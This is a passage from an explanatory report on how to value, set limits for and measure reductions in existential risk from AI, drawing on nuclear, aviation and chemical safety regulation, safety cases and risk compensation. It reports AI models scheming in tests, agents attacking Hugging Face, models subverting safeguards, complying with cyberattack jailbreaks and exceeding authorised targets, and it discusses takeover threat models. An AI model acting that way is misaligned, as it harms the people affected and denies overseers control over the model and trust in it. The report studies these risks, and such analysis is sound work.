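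Real players usually have heirs, which changes the answer. If money is worth as much to a player after his death as during his life, he should pay about twice as much to remove both of two bullets as to remove one, because that lowers his chance of death by twice as much. The common intuition may therefore be sensible in ordinary life.

Human extinction fits the puzzle's conditions unusually well, because nobody would be left to inherit anything. A society with a 10% chance of survival should give up as much as 9% of the value of its way of life to raise that chance by one percentage point, while a society with a 99% chance should give up only 1% to make survival certain. The two improvements are equal when counted in lives, so neither way of counting makes the last percentage point worth more than the others.

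One reply appeals to regret. *Zeckhauser's roulette* describes a player who dies in the two-bullet game as a "dumb cheapskate" who could have avoided death by paying more. In the four-bullet game, he could have died whatever he paid. Regret explains the intuition, but acting on the intuition leads to inconsistency, because the player would pay more after escaping execution than he would have promised beforehand, even though nothing has happened that he had not already taken into account. Some philosophers accept this inconsistency in order to respect the intuition.

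### When certainty is worth paying for

Certainty can also have practical value. Viscusi and colleagues note that removing a risk completely ends the anxiety it causes and frees people from having to think about it. Someone who buys a harmless insecticide doesn't have to lock it away from children. Once smallpox was eradicated, countries could stop vaccinating against it, which they could not have done if the disease had only become a hundred times rarer.

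A true guarantee that an AI could not cause a disaster would bring similar savings, because its developers could stop monitoring it and everyone else could stop worrying about it. People who count expected lives can include these benefits in their calculations, so the benefits are no reason to reject a large reduction in risk when no guarantee is available.

The benefits also depend on the guarantee being real. Dalrymple and colleagues would keep monitoring even the systems they had proved safe, so such a proof could greatly lower the risk, but people would still need to stay vigilant.

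### Tiny probabilities and vast stakes

Multiplying probabilities by stakes can lead to conclusions that many people find absurd. Bostrom considers a 1% chance that the future could hold 10^54 conscious beings living in computer simulations. Lowering the risk of extinction by a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point would then be worth far more than a billion human lives. One critic imagines a choice between a button that saves a billion living people from electrocution and one that lowers the risk of an existential catastrophe by an almost undetectable amount. Pressing the second would be better according to Bostrom's calculation.

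Someone who finds this unacceptable could ignore extremely small probabilities or give less weight to people who may never exist. Neither change would much weaken the case for reducing AI risk if the published estimates are anywhere near right. Greenblatt's plans differ by 68 percentage points, which is not an extremely small difference, and Gowers already counts only people alive now.

One person's contribution may still be tiny. If a thousand mathematicians together lower the risk by 0.1 percentage points, each of them lowers it by one in a million on average, which saves 8,000 lives in expectation. If they all followed a rule of ignoring chances that small, the group would give up the 8 million lives it could expect to save. It makes more sense to apply such a rule to the whole project than to each person's share.

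A more practical problem is that very small benefits are easy to misjudge. Suppose a project has a 51% chance of lowering the risk by 0.1 percentage points and a 49% chance of raising it by the same amount. Its expected benefit is 0.002 points, a fiftieth of the 0.1 points its supporters might claim. If those chances are even slightly wrong, the project could be expected to raise the risk instead.

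## The view that risk must fall below a set limit

Even if every reduction in risk counts, somebody has to decide when a technology is safe enough to use. Engineers who build reactors, airliners and chemical plants use a risk threshold, a maximum level of risk that they or a regulator set in advance. These industries don't promise zero risk, but they reject a design whose risk is above the limit, even if it is a hundred times safer than the last one.

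### How hazardous industries set their limits

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's benchmark for core damage, in which a reactor's fuel overheats and may melt, is a one in 10,000 chance per reactor for each year it runs. The world has a little over 400 power reactors, so if all of them just met the benchmark, one would suffer core damage about every 25 years. Such an accident might not kill anyone, because the containment building may keep the radioactive material in. The benchmark for a large release of that material before people nearby can evacuate is one in 100,000 per reactor per year. The commission's broader goal, adopted in 1986, is that reactor accidents should add no more than 0.1% to the risk of accidental death that people near a plant already face.

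American and European aviation regulators use a figure of one in a billion per flight hour for each failure that would destroy an airliner. They derived it from past accident rates. Airliners used to have about one serious accident per million flight hours, and failures of the aircraft's own systems caused about a tenth of them. Regulators wanted new designs to do no worse, which meant one in 10 million per hour for all systems together. They then assumed that an airliner has about 100 possible failures of this kind and allowed each one a hundredth of that rate.

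A limit of one in a billion per hour is closer to a limit of one in 10,000 per year than it sounds, because an hour is much shorter than a year. An airliner that flies 3,000 hours a year, with 100 possible failures that each just meet the hourly limit, has a 3 in 10,000 chance of a catastrophic failure in that year.

British law also requires operators to keep reducing risk below the limit, until it is "as low as reasonably practicable". Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, explain that an operator may stop only when the cost of a further reduction would be grossly disproportionate to the improvement. The Health and Safety Executive, the British regulator, treats a yearly risk of death above one in 10,000 as intolerable for a member of the public, and a risk below one in a million as broadly acceptable. Between those levels, operators must show that they have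 done everything reasonably practicable.

Suppose a chemical plant exposes each of its 1,000 neighbours to a one in 50,000 risk of death a year. A new valve that halved the risk would save an expected 0.25 lives over 25 years. If the regulator values preventing a death at £2 million, the valve is worth £500,000. The plant should still buy it for £600,000, because that is only slightly more than the benefit, but it need not pay £50 million. Operators therefore have to count every reduction, as Gowers does, but they must also meet the upper limit before weighing costs against benefits.

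### Where a factor of millions comes from

In December 2025 Stuart Russell said that AI companies "need to make the AI systems millions of times safer", Transformer reports. That would reduce the risk to levels that people accept from other sources, such as nuclear reactors or asteroid strikes. Russell thought safe AI was possible, but not without regulation.

Transformer gives no calculation, but the comparison with asteroids suggests one. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord put the existential risk from asteroids and comets at about one in a million over the next century, or one in 100 million a year. A 10% risk of extinction from AI within a decade, the figure that Hinton called not unreasonable, is about 1% a year. Reducing 1% to one in 100 million means dividing the risk by a million. If the risk is 25% over a decade, it must be divided by 2.8 million.

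Reducing a risk of 1% a year by a factor of 100 leaves a risk of one in 10,000 a year, which is still 10,000 times the limit of one in 100 million. In a population of 8 billion, expected deaths would fall from 80 million a year to 800,000, while the limit corresponds to 80.

A hundredfold reduction, to one in 10,000 a year, would be just enough to meet the American benchmark for core damage in reactors. The table shows how much the limit people use affects whether a reduction is enough. Under another British limit, an accident that kills 50 people is intolerable if its probability is above one in 5,000 a year. The table's last row scales that limit in proportion to 8 billion deaths.

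| Yearly limit | Where the limit comes from | Reduction needed from 1% a year | Reduction still needed after a hundredfold cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | Core damage in one reactor; British limit for one member of the public | 100 | None |
| 1 in a million | Level that British regulators call broadly acceptable for one person | 10,000 | 100 |
| 1 in 100 million | Existential risk from asteroids and comets | 1 million | 10,000 |
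| 1 in 800 billion | British limit for an accident with 50 deaths, scaled up | 8 billion | 80 million |

The top row is hard to defend as a limit on extinction, because a damaged reactor core is a local disaster at worst, and the British limit for one person doesn't account for how many others die at the same time. Still, a hundredfold reduction would be a large achievement, because it would lower each person's yearly risk of dying in an AI catastrophe to the most that a British regulator tolerates for somebody living next to a hazardous plant.

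An estimate of the danger can also fall a long way and still be far above a limit. According to Transformer, David Dalrymple lowered his probability of extinction from AI from 40–50% to 5–8% in January 2026, about a sevenfold drop. If the 5% covered a single decade, it would be about 0.5% a year, roughly 500,000 times the asteroid figure.

Engineers also calculate the risk reduction factor they need before they design a safeguard. Feakins and colleagues describe safety integrity levels, where a risk assessment sets the level and the level determines the required factor. In the international standard IEC 61508, the highest level for a safeguard that acts only in an emergency corresponds to a factor of 10,000 to 100,000. Reaching a factor of a million would take at least two safeguards that fail independently, for example with factors of 1,000 each, and a capable AI might look for a way past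 both at once.

### Safety cases and residual risk

A developer who claims to have met a limit has to justify the claim, and many industries require a safety case for this. Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) applies them to the most capable AI systems and takes "safe enough" to mean that a system does not pose unacceptable risk. Somebody therefore has to decide what risk is unacceptable before a safety case can be judged.

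A safety case starts with a main claim, divides it into smaller claims and supports each with evidence. It also needs an argument for why the evidence supports the claim. In an example by Feakins and colleagues, the main claim is that an AI system does not lead to catastrophic impact. The two hazards are that the system might help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and that it might only pretend to be aligned. For each one, the developer has to show what it did to control the hazard during development, at release and afterwards.

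Engineers first try to eliminate a hazard. If they can't, they reduce its likelihood or severity, then record the residual risk. For instance, a developer can't remove every fact relevant to weapons from the training data, so it trains the model to refuse dangerous requests. Some requests will still get through, so it adds another safeguard. A named "risk owner" then decides whether to accept the residual risk or put more resources into reducing it.

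Feakins and colleagues give another example, a training method that OpenAI and the evaluation company Apollo Research reported had cut scheming from over 10% to under 1%. A developer might accept the remaining scheming as residual risk. Whether that is justified depends on what a scheming model could do, because a 1% rate could be tolerable in a model with little access but disastrous in one that could take over.

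Feakins and colleagues criticize existing safety cases for AI mainly for relying too heavily on tests just before release. Engineers judge whether an aircraft is safe from decisions made throughout its design, and tests are only part of the evidence. AI developers, by contrast, tend to argue that a finished model is safe because they could not find anything wrong with it. Feakins and colleagues also warn of "paper safety", in which a safety case becomes a bureaucratic exercise that confirms a decision already made.

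That warning resembles Greenblatt's objection that safety cases can distract companies from collecting useful evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that developers making a good safety case collect evidence about risk from the start of development, when they can still change the design. This answers that objection, but not Greenblatt's worry about companies that would carry on after a bad result.

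### Who accepts the risk at OpenAI

OpenAI moved towards this approach on 28 September 2026, after its agents attacked Hugging Face that summer. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposes requiring structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run (training that rewards results) continues. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star", because each new level of AI capability adds complexity that makes them harder to do rigorously than in aviation or nuclear power.

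Under the guidelines, several people take part in deciding whether to accept the risk. According to 卜淑情, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a colleague must write a dissent, looking for flaws in the safety case and independently assessing the risk, and the training team must respond. Senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, then review the case, and any one of them can veto the run. Auditors get enough access to check the evidence. If somebody finds a problem that could invalidate the case, such as a new security vulnerability, OpenAI must activate a plan for pausing every affected run.

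The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that the guidelines cover reinforcement learning but not the later use of a model inside or outside the company. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, Zvi Mowshowitz writes that following the guidelines fully would be a great improvement, but he doubts that they would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI. He would also give the board and technical staff vetoes, so that the decision doesn't rest with one layer of management.

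By November 2026 OpenAI had introduced safety cases, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). A committee of its foundation's board oversees decisions about whether the protections are sufficient. The company has also signed agreements with four outside assessors. One of them, Apollo, will examine four claims, as described in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*:

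- training did not give models an incentive to subvert their developers' safeguards;
- strong tests do not bring out such behaviour;
- models have not attempted it during internal use;
- the reasoning behind an attempt would be detectable.

If all four were true, they would be good evidence against hidden scheming in the models Apollo examined, but they would not give a probability of catastrophe. Apollo will publish its findings. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, but not to remove findings merely because they are unfavourable. The assessors can expose a weak argument, but OpenAI's own leaders hold the vetoes set out in the guidelines.

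An independent panel examined eight major companies for an earlier review, the winter 2025 edition of the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index (Cumming, 2025, *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*). None had presented an explicit plan for controlling or aligning AI smarter than humans, according to the institute's *Wrapping up 2025*. Without such a plan, a company has no basis for estimating how likely it is to succeed. The institute campaigns against a race to superintelligence, but a company could easily rebut this finding by publishing a plan.

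### Numerical limits for AI

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) examines how AI companies could use numerical limits on risk, as other industries do. Companies had instead defined capability thresholds, which require precautions once a model can do something dangerous. It is easier to test what a model can do than to estimate how much harm will follow. But a capability threshold doesn't show how much risk remains after the precautions are in place, or whether that risk is acceptable.

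A company can use a risk threshold directly, by estimating the risk of releasing a model and releasing it only if the estimate is below the limit. It can also use one indirectly, to set its capability thresholds. Suppose the limit for an attack that kills thousands of people is a one in 10,000 chance per year, and experts expect ten groups a year to attempt one with a model's help. Each attempt can then have at most a one in 100,000 chance of success, so the company would set its capability threshold at the point where the model's help raises the chance above that.

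Koessler and colleagues favour the indirect use for now, because estimates of AI risk are unreliable. They think regulators are the most appropriate choice to set the limits. The indirect method still needs estimates, such as the number of groups in the example, but people make them in advance, without pressure to release a particular model. It is harder to say whether anyone could measure risk well enough to show that a company had met a limit as low as one in 100 million.

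Whoever sets a threshold also has to choose the harm it covers. Feakins and colleagues discuss a definition of catastrophe that starts at thousands of deaths or billions of dollars in damage. A limit suited to that harm would be far too lax for extinction. A limit on extinction risk also has to cover all AI development together, because eight companies that each reached a limit of one in 100 million a year would together run a risk eight times as high.

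Some people would set the limit at zero. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told the UN Security Council in September 2026 that no level of catastrophic risk is acceptable, whether people put it at 10% or 0.1%, according to *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down* (Stanciuc, 2026). Taken literally, this means that even a hundredfold reduction, from 10% to 0.1%, would not be enough. But he also said that companies should not train models without a strong case that the models will stay under human control, and even a strong case leaves some risk.

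### Consent and benefits

Regulators consider whether people have agreed to a risk. The British limit for workers, one in 1,000 a year, is ten times the limit for the public, partly because workers choose their jobs and are paid for them. Almost nobody has agreed to a risk of extinction from AI. *Big Tech execs playing 'Russian roulette' in the AI arms race* (Bove, 2026) reports that Russell made a similar complaint in February 2026, when he accused technology executives of playing Russian roulette.

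In Handelsblatt's *Es ist Zeit, den CEO loszuwerden* (2026), Russell says nobody should build artificial general intelligence until there is a clear way to make it safe that convinces scientists and that the public broadly accepts. He would require companies to prove their systems are safe and beneficial, though he admits that "safe" is much harder to define for AI than for an aircraft.

Broad acceptance is a reasonable standard, but it is not the consent of everyone at risk. Governments already allow reactors that some neighbours oppose. Those neighbours can at least vote, but the US government answers to only about 4% of the people whom an American superintelligence could kill. Altman told the Security Council that labs in San Francisco can't make the most important decisions alone, which suggests that he doesn't think a company's own approval is enough.

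Compensation can sometimes substitute for consent. Mowshowitz argues that some damage from AI training would be acceptable if OpenAI could easily pay for it and did. He sees unlimited or catastrophic damage as very different, and extinction would leave nobody to compensate.

A limit also depends on the benefits people expect from taking the risk. About 60 million people die each year. Suppose having advanced AI a year earlier would prevent 1% of those deaths, or 600,000. If only the 8 billion people now alive count, a one-off extinction risk of about one in 13,000 would cancel that benefit. If an existential catastrophe is equivalent to losing 10^16 lives, as Bostrom estimates, a risk of about one in 17 billion would cancel it. People who agree on the facts could therefore set limits that differ by a factor of more than a million.

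### Whether limits on accidents can apply to extinction

Feakins and colleagues note that extinction appears to have infinite severity in an ordinary risk assessment, which combines likelihood with severity. They suggest that the British rule eases this problem by letting a developer stop when further reductions would cost too much. But the rule works only if someone gives extinction a finite value. If the harm were infinite, no cost would be disproportionate to reducing it, and the developer could never stop.

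Placing even a modest finite value on each life requires a great deal of spending to reduce risk. At £2 million for each death, an extinction risk of 1% a year represents an expected loss of £160 trillion a year, which is more than the world economy produces. After a hundredfold reduction in risk, the expected loss would still be £1.6 trillion a year. At a risk of one in 100 million a year, it would be £160 million, so even a company that had met that limit would have to pay £160 million a year for a safeguard that removed the remaining risk. This calculation counts only people now alive.

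Scaling up from smaller accidents gives even less stable answers. If twice as many deaths count as twice as bad, the British limit for accidents with 50 deaths becomes one in 800 billion a year for 8 billion deaths. A Dutch guideline for hazardous plants allows an accident with ten deaths once in 100,000 years, and requires one with ten times as many deaths to be a hundred times rarer. Extended to 8 billion deaths, it gives a limit of about one in 64 billion trillion a year. Neither rule was designed for extinction, and the asteroid risk that humanity already lives with is far above both limits.

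Industries also correct their limits and designs after accidents, which they could not do after extinction. The world's power reactors have run for about 20,000 reactor-years, and at least five cores have melted or partly melted, at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima. That is about one meltdown per 4,000 reactor-years, worse than the American benchmark of one per 10,000. Engineers and regulators made changes after each accident.

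## The view that partial safety can increase harm

In *AI Safety: A Climb to Armageddon?*, Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2024) accept that AI threatens humanity's existence, but argue that under certain assumptions safety measures are "actively dangerous". Such measures might prevent small accidents that people could survive and learn from, as reactor engineers could from meltdowns, and leave the world to face a much larger accident later. The three philosophers offer this as a puzzle in which anyone who finds the conclusion unacceptable has to decide which premise to give up.

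### The doomed climber

In one analogy for this view, a rock climber is certain to fall. Four feet up, she asks an onlooker for chalk to improve her grip. The onlooker should refuse, because the chalk can't prevent the fall but would let her climb higher first, and she might then die instead of breaking a few bones.

Applied to AI, the argument has four premises:

- AI will certainly fail at some point, in the sense of directly causing at least 10,000 deaths.
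- The more powerful people expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse they should expect things to go.
- Safety measures raise the expected power of AI at its first failure.
- People should not do what they expect to make things worse.

If all four are true, people should not make AI safer. Suppose a failure today would kill 10,000 people, and each year of progress multiplies the toll by ten. If safety measures delay AI's first failure from two years from now to five, it kills a billion people instead of a million.

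Most safety measures escape the argument. Sterilising surgical instruments, for example, doesn't lead to more dangerous instruments.

Cappelen and colleagues concede that the harm in the climbing case has a limit, since every fall above a certain height is fatal. The harm from AI may have a limit too. If AI could already kill everyone by the time it would fail without safety measures, postponing the failure would add no deaths and would give people more years of life. Cappelen and colleagues reply that the harm from AI may have no limit, because AI could torture people forever instead of killing them.

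### Optimism, mitigation and holism

Cappelen and colleagues argue that making AI disasters rarer is not enough, even if optimists are right that failure is not certain. A longer wait for the next disaster gives AI time to become more powerful, so safety would have to improve faster than the danger grows. They doubt that it can, because safety measures depend on fallible regulators, programmers and off switches, and because safety demands precision, whereas a powerful system can do great damage by acting at random. If AI strengthened safety measures and threats equally, they argue, chance fluctuations would sometimes put the threats ahead, and one lapse is enough for a disaster even if safety measures are usually stronger.

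These are good reasons to doubt that safety will ever be perfect, but they don't mean failure is certain. Whether a small risk eventually makes failure nearly certain depends on how fast the risk falls, which is part of the dispute about accumulation.

Others accept that AI will fail but hope to limit the damage. Cappelen and colleagues, who call this mitigation, reply that repairing damage is even harder than preventing it, and that mitigation might make the timing of failures less predictable. In the example above, a failure after exactly three years kills 10 million people. If the failure is equally likely to come after two years or four, the expected toll is about 50 million, although the average wait is still three years.

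Proponents of this view concede that handles fixed to the rock could be worth providing even if the climber went higher, because they would help her avoid a fall and give her something to grab if she slipped. Some AI safeguards resemble handles more than chalk. Limiting what an AI can access, for instance, can prevent some failures and reduce the damage from others.

Holists consider later failures as well as the first. Suppose a terrorist plans to blow up a village of 2,000 people, then a town of 30,000, then a city of 400,000, and only the village can be saved. Saving it makes the first successful attack fifteen times as deadly, but it is obviously right. Cappelen and colleagues answer that nobody can be sure the later disasters will happen whether or not the first one does, because the loss of the village might prompt precautions that save the town.

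That answer depends on people learning from a small disaster. Yet when other holists suggest that people might learn from a larger one, Cappelen and colleagues reply that human institutions may be too slow to apply the lessons. The climber has to stop when she breaks her bones, but AI developers might carry on after an early failure. Withholding safety measures would then lead to the small disaster without preventing the large one.

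### Which premise the other positions reject

People who value every reduction in risk reject the premise that failure is certain. Greenblatt's estimates of the risk of takeover, for example, are all well below 100%. But partial safety might still increase expected harm even if failure isn't certain. If safety measures replaced a certain failure that killed a million people with a 1% chance of one that killed 8 billion, expected deaths would rise from 1 million to 80 million, even though failure would be a hundred times less likely.

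Dalrymple and colleagues also reject the view that failure is certain, because a verifier could block every action it can't prove safe. Yudkowsky and Soares think failure is almost certain with current methods, but not with every possible method. In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne analyse four ways humanity might survive, two of which involve a plateau in AI's development.

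People who favour a fixed risk limit can reject the premise that safety measures mean AI will be more powerful when it first fails. If regulators enforced the limit, a developer could not use a safety gain to justify a more dangerous system.

Yampolskiy, who thinks lasting control is impossible, can reject the same premise for a different reason. He supports safety work because companies are pressing ahead anyway. A commenter in an online discussion of Cappelen and colleagues' paper similarly said that people are "rushing in headlong" without any promising alignment method. Another objected that the paper overlooks pausing, the main measure people like Yudkowsky want. A pause would limit how powerful AI becomes, and therefore how much harm a failure could do.

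### The break-even point

Safety measures can backfire even if failure is far from certain. People may respond to a safer system by using it more, or more dangerously, which economists call risk compensation. In its simplest form:

total risk = risk per use × amount of use

If a system becomes a hundred times safer and people then use it a hundred times more, the total risk is unchanged.

Suppose an AI agent has a one in 10 billion chance of causing a catastrophe each time it performs a task. At a million tasks a year, the yearly risk is one in 10,000. The developer then makes each task a hundred times safer. If customers give the agent 20 times as many tasks, the yearly risk falls to one in 50,000, a fifth of what it was. If they give it 500 times as many, the risk rises to one in 2,000, five times what it was.

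Each task may also become more dangerous. If customers give the agent 20 times as many tasks and each is 10 times as risky, the total risk doubles despite the hundredfold improvement.

The formula works for small risks that arise separately with each use, but not for a hidden flaw that would make the system seize power at the first opportunity.

Even at break-even, people benefit by getting a hundred times as much use for the same risk. In *Notes on risk compensation*, the economist Philip Trammell observes that if aircraft still crashed as often as the Wright brothers' first prototypes, nobody would fly and there would be fewer crashes. Few people would want to go back to those aircraft, but accepting as much or more total risk in exchange for more use is harder to defend when the accident is extinction.

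### Evidence from cars

The best-known evidence for risk compensation comes from American roads. In the 1960s the US government began to require seat belts, padded instrument panels, dual brakes, energy-absorbing steering columns and stronger windshields. According to Econlib's *What the Peltzman Effect Is and Isn't*, the economist Sam Peltzman found that these rules did not reduce deaths. He concluded that more deaths among pedestrians and others outside the cars had offset the benefit to those inside. Peltzman's *Regulation of Automobile Safety* (1975) describes the evidence more cautiously, as broadly consistent with "some increase in driver risk-taking".

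Other researchers disputed the result. *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"* (Robertson, 1977) pointed to several studies in which seat belts and safer designs substantially reduced deaths among occupants. *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour* (Crandall and Graham, 1984) found some offsetting but concluded that the direct effects of the safety devices "appear to swamp" it.

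Trammell notes that many later studies found little or no risk compensation, although the evidence for a large effect is especially strong in NASCAR stock-car racing. He suggests that racers compensate more because driving slightly faster can win a race, whereas an ordinary driver gains little from recklessness. He also warns that studies can miss the effect because drivers may take years to notice that their cars are safer. He argues that some compensation must exist, since people would surely drive more carefully if their steering wheels had spikes pointed at their chests.

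AI companies competing for a lead may be more like racing drivers than commuters, but the studies of drivers can't show how strongly those companies would respond.

### When a company offsets a safety gain

In Trammell's model, a rational company could respond to safety work by deploying an AI so much more capable that the overall risk rises. The company chooses C, the capability of the AI it deploys. The chance of survival is e^(−C/S), where S is the amount of safety work, so multiplying S by 100 divides the cumulative hazard, C/S, by 100 at any given capability. The company's payoff is C + k if people survive, where k is the value it places on life without AI, and zero if they don't.

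The company does best by choosing C = S − k, or by deploying nothing if S is less than k. In the table, k = 1. In the last column, capability above 10 brings no further benefit to the company, so the company stops at 10.

| Safety work, S | Chance of survival, no ceiling on useful capability | Chance of survival, ceiling of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 61% | 61% |
| 11 | 40% | 40% |
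| 50 | 38% | 82% |
| 200 | 37% | 95% |

Increasing safety work a hundredfold, from 2 to 200, lowers the chance of survival from 61% to 37% if there is no ceiling, but raises it to 95% if there is one. Even with the ceiling, smaller increases still lower the chance of survival.

Trammell thinks risk compensation is usually only partial, and he takes no firm view of its size for AI. A commenter replied that companies can offset a safety gain only if fear of an accident is holding them back, and that such fear was hardly restraining them. Trammell agreed that companies showed little restraint at the time but thought it might grow. A company that promises to pause when its safeguards are inadequate is showing such restraint, so a better safeguard could lead it to go further than it otherwise would.

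### Competition between companies

Competition can strengthen the effect. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* describes a 2022 model by Robert Trager and colleagues in which rivals respond to a safety breakthrough by building riskier systems, which can completely cancel the breakthrough's benefit. Large improvements still help, because companies eventually reach a level of performance that is too expensive to exceed. In some versions of the model, a safety improvement raises total risk, but Modeling Cooperation considers this "highly unlikely" in practice.

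*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies advancing towards a danger that threatens both. In the model, the companies can race forever if the risk is low but not if it is high, so making AI safer could keep a race going.

People may respond less to the level of risk than these models assume. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) describes a game in which people chose between safe and unsafe development at three levels of risk. Falling behind pushed players towards unsafe choices. If companies behave similarly, a safety technique that helps a trailing company catch up might make it less reckless.

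Partial regulation can also backfire. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models a developer of general-purpose AI and the specialist firms that adapt it. In the model, weak safety standards for the specialists alone can make the final product less safe, but suitable standards for both the developer and the specialists improve safety and performance.

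### Safety techniques that raise capability

A safety technique can also increase the danger directly by making AI more capable. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgments of its answers, makes AI both more reliable and more useful. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) warns that safety research can make AI risks arrive sooner, and recommends that researchers report how their work affects general capabilities alongside its safety results.

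Some researchers have warned of such side effects. *The Expertise Problem* (2022), a paper on learning from human feedback, acknowledges that better methods might hasten existential risk and help more people train AI for antisocial purposes. *Representation Engineering* (2023), a paper on reading and adjusting a model's internal states, says its method doesn't broadly improve capabilities but might make people worry less about deceptive AI and so encourage companies or countries to race harder. Neither paper measures these possible harms.

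The researcher Wei Dai generalised this concern in *Legible vs Illegible AI Safety Problems* (2025). He calls a problem legible if company leaders and policymakers understand it well enough that they probably wouldn't deploy an AI until it was solved. Suppose a legible problem and one these decision-makers don't recognise would each take five years to solve. If extra work solves the legible problem in two years, they would deploy the AI with the other problem unsolved. Dai therefore thinks making hidden problems obvious is almost as good as solving them.

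One commenter was suspicious of any argument that people should avoid doing something good because others might respond badly. Dai himself mentions another objection, which he attributes to Christiano, that researchers sometimes have to solve a legible problem before they can make progress on a hidden one.

### Safetywashing

Companies can also present a gain in capability as a gain in safety. To investigate how easily this could happen, *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) combined models' results on standard tests of knowledge and reasoning into a single capability score, then checked how closely results on each safety test correlated with that score.

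Scores on many safety tests correlated closely with capability. Among chat models, MT-Bench, a test of how well answers match human preferences, had a 78.7% correlation with capability, higher than the 67.5% average correlation among the capability tests themselves. A developer could therefore have improved its score on this supposed test of alignment by training a larger model.

A safety gain can be real even when scores on the safety test correlate highly with capability, because more capable systems can make fewer accidental errors. But they can also do more harm if somebody misuses them, and the test doesn't show whether safety has improved faster than the danger has grown. Ren and colleagues recommended that future safety tests report their correlation with capability.

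These results cover models from 2024 and earlier. Researchers have since tested for more specific dangers, such as scheming. Greater capability doesn't obviously fix these dangers and might make them harder to detect.

Safetywashing makes risk compensation worse if developers believe their own claims. Suppose a company thinks a technique has cut its system's risk per use to a tenth, when it has only halved it. If the company then allows ten times as much use, the total risk rises fivefold.

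### Whether safety research enables the danger

Tam Hunt, who wrote the Russian roulette essay with Yampolskiy, objects to safety research more broadly in Scientific American's *AI Safety Research Only Enables the Dangers of Runaway Superintelligence*. He argues that a superintelligence would exploit any hole in its safeguards. If no one can build safeguards without holes, he writes, efforts at safer AI "amount to enabling irresponsible development", because they let people assume that somebody will find a solution in time.

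Jan Leike, then OpenAI's head of AI safety, told Hunt that nothing in the real world is perfect, only "good enough" or "not good enough". Yampolskiy also disagreed with Hunt, suggesting that safety work might raise the chance of aligned AI from 1% to 2%. Hunt thought an increase from one in a trillion to two in a trillion was more likely. For a population of 8 billion, Yampolskiy's increase would save 80 million lives in expectation, while Hunt's would save less than a hundredth of a life.

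Safety research can make matters worse only if it also speeds up development or makes a halt less likely. Suppose governments have a 10% chance of stopping superintelligence permanently, and people otherwise survive only if AI is aligned, which has a 1% chance. The overall chance of survival is 10.9%. If safety research doubles the chance of alignment but reassures governments so much that the chance of a halt falls to 5%, the chance of survival drops to 6.9%. If the chance of a halt falls only to 9.5%, the chance of survival rises to 11.3%.

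Hunt gives no evidence of how much safety research reassures governments. His argument is also much weaker for anyone who expects the research to achieve more. If the research raised the chance of alignment from 1% to 50%, it would be worth doing even if it ruled out a halt.

### What would show that AI developers offset safety gains

A company that speeds up development after a safety improvement might have done so anyway, so the speedup alone would not show offsetting. Better evidence would be a record that the company held back a model because of a particular danger, then released it once a new technique reduced that danger. OpenAI's guidelines, with their written dissents and vetoes, could produce such records, though outsiders would need access to them.

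Researchers would also need to know how much of the safety gain was offset by increased use. They could measure serious incidents per task and the number of tasks before and after a company adopted a technique. If incidents per task fell by 90% but total incidents fell by only half, use must have grown fivefold. Only the growth that the technique caused would count as offsetting. If some companies adopted the technique earlier than others, researchers could estimate that share by comparing how quickly use grew at each company.

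They should also check whether a company cut other safety work after adopting the technique. Trammell calls this crowding out, and it can erase a safety gain even if capability and use stay the same. Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* describes a related problem. Companies under outside pressure may choose the measures that best satisfy their critics, which may not be the ones that reduce risk most. A long list of new safeguards is therefore weak evidence that total risk has fallen.

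The comparison would have to run long enough to catch a delayed response. Trammell warns that a researcher who sees no change a month after publishing a safety paper has learned little about its long-run effect. It would be evidence against offsetting if, over several years, companies that adopted a safety technique kept their other safeguards and did not release models sooner or give them more access than similar companies that did not adopt it.

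## Whether a reduction in AI risk can be measured

AI has not yet caused an existential catastrophe, so researchers count smaller failures instead, such as a model deceiving its users in a test. Some of these failures have become much rarer. For example, Feakins and colleagues discuss anti-scheming training from OpenAI and Apollo Research that cut scheming more than tenfold.

If training makes a model scheme a tenth as often in tests, the risk of catastrophe may fall by more than that, by less, or not at all. Imagine 100,000 test runs in which a model schemes 10,000 times, and ten of those schemes would be catastrophic in the real world. Training that prevented 9,000 of the harmless schemes and none of the ten would cut scheming tenfold and leave the risk of catastrophe unchanged. Scheming in tests and the risk of catastrophe fall by the same factor only if training makes mild and severe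 failures rarer in the same proportion, both in tests and in real use.

### Four tests of one model

GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began releasing in September 2026, shows how much a reduction factor can depend on the test. The table compares it with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI ran the first three tests, and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, ran the fourth.

| Failure | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Change |
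|---|---|---|---|
| Complying with a jailbreak that asks for help with a cyberattack | 41% | 8.5% | 4.8 times lower |
| Going beyond an authorised target | 48% | 0% | No failures seen |
| Serious misbehaviour in simulated coding work | 73 flags | 34 flags | 2.1 times lower |
| Completing an unrequested attack in a simulation | 6.3% | 29.2% | 4.6 times higher |

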